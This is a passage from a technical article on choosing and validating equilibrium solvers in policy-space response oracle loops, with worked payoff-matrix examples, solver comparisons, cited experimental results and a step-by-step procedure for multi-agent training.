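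If the solver returns a valid-looking profile that is not an equilibrium, training continues normally but against the wrong opponents. One symptom is that the oracle may return a policy that the player already has and that earns more than the player's current strategy. With exact payoffs, this cannot happen at a true equilibrium of the empirical game, because no policy in the game earns more than the equilibrium strategy.

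### A validation routine

The routine below takes the payoff matrices and the solver's output. The matrices should be the original ones, as they were before the program added constants, deleted duplicates or perturbed anything.

```
given: A (m×n), B (m×n), x, y, and a tolerance tol
reject unless x has m entries and y has n entries
reject unless every entry is a finite number
reject unless every entry is at least −10⁻⁹
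reject unless x and y each sum to 1, within 10⁻⁹
set negative entries to 0 and rescale x and y to sum to 1
row regret    := max(Ay)  − xᵀAy
column regret := max(Bᵀx) − xᵀBy
accept only if row regret ≤ tol and column regret ≤ tol
```

The small allowance for negative entries is needed because correct solvers produce them. In Nashpy's documented output for Game 3, vertex enumeration gives some probabilities as "−0.", which is how the program prints a tiny negative number after rounding. The last line should read "accept only if" rather than "reject if the regret exceeds tol", because "nan > tol" is false and a regret of "nan" would therefore pass.

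The old Lemke–Howson output for Game 3 was (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the row player and a single "nan" for the column player. It fails the first test because the column player has three strategies. Suppose a programmer replaces any "nan" with the correct column strategy, (1/2, 1/2, 0). The patched profile has the right shape and valid probabilities. All three rows earn −1/2 against that column strategy, so the row player's regret is zero. But against (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the column player earns 2/3 from column 4 and 1/3 from column 5. The substituted strategy mixes these two columns equally and earns 1/2, so the column player's regret is 1/6.

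| Output | Valid probabilities? | Row regret | Column regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3, as returned | no | – | – |
| Game 3, with "nan" patched | yes | 0 | 1/6 |
| Game 2, after skipping a zero ratio | yes | 0 | 2 |

Only the regret test catches the last two. It has to cover both players, since in each case one player's regret is zero.

A tolerance of about a millionth of the payoff range allows for rounding in an exact solver. A solver that only approximates an equilibrium needs a looser tolerance, and in that case the program should record the regret it accepted.

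### A correct solver still has to choose

Rows 2 and 3 of Game 3 have identical payoffs against the three columns found so far. They may still differ against a column that the column player has not found yet. Suppose the full game has one more column:

| Extended Game 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
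| **Row 3** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The equilibria of the empirical game are (1/2, t, 1/2 − t) against (1/2, 1/2, 0), for any t from 0 to 1/2, and the column player earns 1/2 in all of them. Against the same row strategy, column 7 would pay the row player

−3t + (1/2 − t) = 1/2 − 4t.

The column player would therefore earn 4t − 1/2 from it, which is 4t − 1 more than the equilibrium payoff. The gain is positive exactly when t exceeds 1/4.

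If the solver returns t = 0, column 7 is worse for the column player than the current strategy. The row player has no other rows to try, so the loop stops at an equilibrium of the full game, even though column 7 never entered the empirical game. If the solver returns t = 1/2, the column player gains 1 by switching to column 7. The program adds the column, simulates three new cells and solves again. In the enlarged game, the row player's equilibrium strategies are those with t at most 1/4, so any correct solver ends the loop in the next round.

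Small details determine whether the result is t = 0 or t = 1/2. The lexicographic rule can give either value, depending on the order of the powers of ε. Deleting row 2 as a duplicate forces t = 0, and deleting row 3 forces t = 1/2. In Nashpy, support enumeration lists t = 1/2 first and vertex enumeration lists t = 0 first, so a program that takes the first equilibrium listed would continue with one method and stop with the other.

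Both runs end correctly. Zhang and Sandholm's finiteness argument holds whichever equilibrium the solver returns in each round. In a full game with m rows and n columns, the loop can add at most m + n − 2 strategies after the first pair, and the stopping test covers every strategy in the full game. So with exact payoffs and best responses, the loop always ends at an equilibrium, though the solver's choices affect how many rounds it takes. In a general-sum game, those choices can also change which full-game equilibrium the loop reaches, and therefore the players' payoffs.

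The rule for selecting an equilibrium can greatly change the number of rounds, and a rule that sounds sensible can be slow. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's games, two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. If one number is exactly one higher than the other, the player who named it earns a small amount and the other player loses a larger amount. If the numbers are equal, both players get zero, and in every other case both lose. When both players are limited to the numbers 0 to t, both naming t is an equilibrium, and the best response to it is t + 1. This equilibrium has a total payoff of zero, and every other equilibrium has a negative total. A solver that always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff therefore adds the numbers one at a time.

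*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any selection rule that uses only the empirical game, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric N×N zero-sum game on which the loop either fails or has to add every strategy. For some of these games, a rule that uses payoffs from the full game needs at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies in an equilibrium's support, but the analyst does not have those payoffs.

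### Learned responses and noisy payoffs

The finiteness argument weakens when the oracle is a learning program. In the extended Game 3 with t = 1/2, a learner that fails to find column 7 reports no gain, and the loop stops at a profile where the column player could still gain 1 by deviating. With t = 0, the same failure does no harm. So when the oracle is a learner, selection can affect the quality of the final answer as well as the number of rounds.

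According to *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026), the computation can safely stop when an exact best-response check finds no profitable deviation from the equilibrium of the final empirical game, because that equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) states that such a check is feasible only in small discrete games. In larger games, researchers use learned responses to estimate the regret, which gives only a lower bound on it.

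Learned policies also make novelty an unreliable stopping test. Two training runs almost never produce identical networks, so a program that runs until the oracle returns nothing new may never stop. A program that stops as soon as the oracle repeats itself can end at a wrong profile, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. A test based on the size of the gain avoids both problems.

Noise also inflates the estimated gain. Suppose the analyst compares ten new policies that are all as good as the current strategy, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.9. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.4 above the true value, so the chosen policy will appear to be an improvement when it isn't. Simulating that policy again and using only the new results removes this bias.

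Errors in the matrix do not all matter equally. Let Â be the estimated payoffs, A the true ones, and D = Â − A the errors. If the row player's regret in the estimated game is at most s, then for every row i

(Ay)ᵢ = (Ây)ᵢ − (Dy)ᵢ ≤ xᵀÂy + s − (Dy)ᵢ = xᵀAy + s + xᵀDy − (Dy)ᵢ.

The row player's true regret against the policies found so far is therefore at most

s + xᵀDy + maxᵢ(−Dy)ᵢ.

Lanier and colleagues prove this sharper bound. The solver's error s adds to the sampling error, so setting the solver tolerance far below the sampling error gains little. The matrix errors enter the bound only through Dy, which gives no weight to columns that the column player does not use. On three synthetic games, this kind of bound was four to six times tighter than the usual one, which is twice the largest error anywhere in the matrix.

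The bound also tells the analyst where to spend simulations. Each player's policies need accurate payoffs only against the opponent's support. In a 20×20 game in which both supports have size four, that is

20 × 4 + 20 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 144

of the 400 cells. Errors in the other 256 cannot affect either player's regret at this profile, although they may have affected which profile the solver found.

### Substitute solvers

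Lemke–Howson with the lexicographic rule handles any two-player game, and several other methods can replace it or check it.

**Linear programming** is the natural choice for zero-sum games. The row player looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff v:

maximise v subject to (Aᵀx)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j, Σxᵢ = 1 and x ≥ 0.

Li and colleagues give a second program of the same form for the column player's strategy. The formulation remains valid when there are ties, and standard linear programming software has rules for handling them. In Game 3, the constraints from columns 4 and 5 force x₁ = 1/2 and v = −1/2 but leave t free. According to the Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026), its `lp` solver returns one corner of the set of equilibria, here t = 0 or t = 1/2.

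The method needs B = −A. If the full game is zero-sum but the program estimates or rounds the two players' payoffs separately, B may not equal −A exactly. Using (A − B)/2 as the row player's matrix fixes this, and the error in each entry is at most the larger of the two original errors.

**Support enumeration** can be exact, but the number of pairs of supports grows exponentially. A common shortcut tries only pairs of equal size, which suffices in a nondegenerate game. An n×n game still has C(2n, n) − 1 of these pairs, or 184,755 for n = 10 and about 138 billion for n = 20. QuantEcon's routine always uses the shortcut, while Nashpy uses it only if the user sets `non_degenerate=True`. In a degenerate game the shortcut can miss equilibria. In Game 2 it finds the isolated equilibrium and one point on the segment, row 1 with column 4, but misses the rest of the segment, where the column player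 mixes two columns against a single row.

Enumeration can still find one equilibrium quickly if it starts with likely supports. The Gambit Project's `enumpoly` solver begins with equal-sized supports in two-player games. If a program searches from small supports to large ones and stops at the first equilibrium, it will favour equilibria with few strategies, so the next policy trains against few opponents.

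**Vertex enumeration** lists every extreme equilibrium, including those that Lemke–Howson paths cannot reach. The analyst can then choose one by a rule, such as taking the equilibrium closest to the previous round's. Savani and von Stengel put the method's practical limit at about 25 to 30 strategies per player, which a long PSRO run will exceed.

**Replicator dynamics** come from evolutionary game theory. Each policy's probability changes at a rate proportional to its advantage over the current average:

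dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy),

where t here means time. The column player's probabilities follow the same rule. In matching pennies the probabilities circle the equilibrium without reaching it. In zero-sum games the average over time converges to an equilibrium, but general-sum games offer no such guarantee. Lanctot and colleagues used a projected version that keeps every probability above a minimum. The update requires no pivots or ratio tests, so ties cannot stop it.

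Wang and colleagues use multiplicative weights, a related learning method that raises a policy's weight exponentially with its past payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and k policies per player, the regrets of the two average strategies after T steps sum to at most 2√(2 ln k / T). For 20 policies per player, about 240,000 steps guarantee a sum of at most 0.01. A typical run may need far fewer, but linear programming solves the same small problem exactly.

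**Logit equilibrium** replaces exact best responses with smooth ones. Each player chooses strategy i with probability proportional to exp(λuᵢ), where uᵢ is the strategy's expected payoff and λ sets how strongly the player favours better strategies. With m strategies, a player's regret is at most (ln m)/λ, so with 20 strategies, a λ of about 300 keeps regret to 0.01 or less. Gambit's `logit` solver follows a path of these equilibria as λ grows. The path starts at equal probabilities, so the method has a built-in rule for selecting among equilibria.

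Replicator dynamics and logit equilibrium handle the tie in Game 3 the same way. Rows 2 and 3 always have equal payoffs, so their probabilities stay equal if they start equal, and the result approaches t = 1/4. Column 7 then gives the column player the same payoff as column 4. The loop stops if the approximation is close enough, because the gain from column 7 cannot exceed the column player's regret in the empirical game.

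**Correlated equilibrium** is a different solution concept. A mediator draws a pair of strategies from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium even in general-sum games. A 20×20 game has 400 probabilities and 760 such conditions. The objective determines which equilibrium is selected, for example the one with the highest total payoff.

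However, the result is a joint distribution rather than a pair of independent strategies. In the concert game, a mediator could toss one coin and send both people to Bach or both to Stravinsky, and each would expect 2.5. If the program keeps only each player's own probabilities, the players toss separate coins, and each has a regret of 0.25. In zero-sum games, the players' separate probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the training step must draw opponents from the joint distribution, and the stopping test must measure how much a player could gain by disobeying the mediator.

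| Solver | Exact equilibrium? | Cost | Result in Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemke–Howson, lexicographic | yes, any two-player game | usually low, exponential at worst | t = 0 in the given order |
| Linear programming | yes, zero-sum only | polynomial | a corner with `lp` |
| Support enumeration | yes | exponential | t = 1/2 first in Nashpy |
| Vertex enumeration | yes, lists all extreme equilibria | up to about 25–30 strategies | t = 0 first in Nashpy |
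| Replicator dynamics, averaged | approximate, zero-sum only | many cheap steps | t = 1/4 |
| Logit equilibrium | approximate | path-following | t = 1/4 |
| Correlated equilibrium | joint distribution | polynomial | depends on the objective |

"Exact" assumes exact arithmetic, or a sensible tolerance.

### Measured effects of the choice

An exact equilibrium of the empirical game is not always the best target. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have found only rock and paper. The equilibrium is paper, which scissors beats for a gain of 1. If a player instead plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, the best replies are paper and scissors, and each earns only 1/3. That mixture has positive regret in the empirical game but is much less exploitable in the full game. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) uses separate notation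 for regret in the empirical game and regret in the full game. A loop should log both separately, because the first tests the solver and the second also depends on which policies are missing.

In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) stopped replicator dynamics early, once regret in the empirical game reached a set level. They found that the regret of the profile used as the training target strongly indicated how well the loop explored. A solver that stops early like this needs a validation tolerance that matches its intended regret.

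*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) isolates selection more directly by comparing two kinds of Nash equilibrium, using empirical game trees for a bargaining game with private valuations. One version of the loop trained against an ordinary Nash equilibrium and the other against a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which must also be an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree and so excludes threats that a player would not carry out. The researchers ran each version 25 times per setting, for at most 30 rounds, and compared the areas under the regret curves.

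The subgame-perfect target reduced regret faster when the program extended the tree at a moderate rate. The reported differences were significant in three of the four comparisons at those rates (p = 0.007, 0.006 and 0.021). The advantage was less consistent at other rates. It appeared even when progress was measured with an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which suggests that the better target led to better policies. Both solvers were approximate, so the comparison does not involve exact equilibria.

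*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* compares more solvers by running PSRO for 100 rounds with exact payoffs and exact best responses on 18 games, including poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship. The baselines were equal probabilities, linear programming for the two-player games, projected replicator dynamics, regret matching and AlphaRank, an evolutionary ranking method. A search by a language model produced one new solver. The researchers then tested which of its parts mattered and used the results to design a simpler one. Both new solvers finished in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

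The simpler of the two solvers repeatedly subtracts the average payoff of all policies from each policy's payoff, adds up the differences, and plays policies in proportion to their positive totals. It runs for 1,000 steps plus 20 for each additional policy and returns the average strategy, but it has no convergence proof. Because each solver supplied both the training opponents and the final profile, the rankings don't show how much of the improvement came from better policies. The experiments on random matrix games used only three or more players, on the grounds that linear programming would trivially win on two-player zero-sum games.

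The best setting can change when responses are imperfect. Wang and colleagues keep one learning process running throughout the loop and give each new policy the weight it would have if it had been available from the start. An older method resets all weights to be equal. For example, if two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new policy gets weight 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, instead of the 1/3 each that the older method gives.

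On Kuhn poker with exact responses, this method found policies whose equilibrium had almost no exploitability after about 20 oracle calls, compared with about 55 for the equal reset. On the larger Leduc poker, it also had the lowest average exploitability at the end. But it did worse on Leduc than the equal reset when the oracle was made unreliable, either by replacing each action with a random one 10 percent of the time or by training against only ten sampled opponents. A version that relied less on past payoffs did best under these conditions, but its setting was chosen after the results were known. An analyst who uses reinforcement learning should therefore be cautious about rankings obtained with exact oracles.

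When resources allow, the loop can train against several targets. Zhang and colleagues generate responses to a range of mixtures and keep the one that most reduces the exploitability achievable with the enlarged set of policies. With an exact oracle, the loop still ends at an equilibrium if the range always includes the empirical game's Nash equilibrium and the program keeps the response to it when candidates tie. In the extended Game 3, training against both t = 0 and t = 1/2 would find column 7 whichever corner the solver returns.

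### A working procedure

The following procedure is for a two-player loop that aims at a Nash equilibrium.

1. **Fix the settings before the run.** Choose one solver, arithmetic, tie-breaking rule and first label, and keep the strategies in a fixed order. Test the solver on Games 2 and 3 and on the 5×5 game that causes cycling, using every first label.
2. **Save the payoffs.** For each cell, store the mean, the number of simulations and the standard error. Reuse these values in later rounds, so that the solver's target changes only when the data change.
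3. **Prepare a copy for the solver.** Round the payoffs if the solver uses fractions. Remove rows or columns that are identical in both matrices, and record how to restore them.
4. **Solve with a limit.** Use linear programming if the game is zero-sum, and otherwise Lemke–Howson with the lexicographic rule. Run the solver in a separate process so that the program can end it after a set time. Check any flag that reports whether it finished.
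5. **Restore and validate.** Put deleted strategies back with probability zero and run the validation routine on the original matrices.
6. **If validation fails, save the matrices and try the fallbacks in order.**
   - Try another first label. QuantEcon's `capping` option automates this by giving each label a small number of pivots, such as 10, before moving to the next. The last label gets the full limit.
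   - Use a different program with exact arithmetic, such as Gambit's `lcp`.
   - If the game is small, enumerate supports of all sizes, or vertices.
   - Add small random numbers to the payoffs, save them, and allow for the extra regret.
   - As a last resort, use an averaged learning method and record the regret of its result.
7. **If every fallback fails, pause the run.** Reusing the previous round's profile is not a safe substitute. An exact oracle would face the same opponents and could return the same responses, so the loop would make no progress.
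8. **Log the result.** Record the solver's name and version, the arithmetic, tolerances, tie-breaking rule, strategy order, first label and any random seed. Add the matrices, the profile, both regrets and any fallback. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a change in the training opponents came from new payoffs or from a different choice among equilibria.
9. **Train the responses and measure their gains with new simulations.** If an old policy shows a clear gain, simulate its payoffs again before adding anything, because the profile has already passed validation and the estimates are the likely cause.
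10. **Stop when the gains are small for both players.** Require the upper end of a confidence interval for each gain to be below the threshold. Before accepting the stop, train again for longer and from several random starting points. If the solver can supply another equilibrium, train against that too.

The stopping threshold should suit the simulation budget. Konicki and colleagues stopped their bargaining runs when the new responses improved on the current profile by no more than 0.1. In the earlier example with an average payoff of 95.9, payoffs from individual simulations have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Estimating a gain with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 6,500 simulations each of the new policy and the current strategy.

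The loop can take far more rounds if it stops only when the gain is exactly zero. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player chooses a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it, with payoffs of 1 and −1. The exact equilibrium uses every string, so for k = 20 the loop needs more than a million rounds whatever the solver selects. Once both players have the same t strings, the most either can gain is 2/t, so a threshold of 0.01 ends the loop after about 400 rounds.
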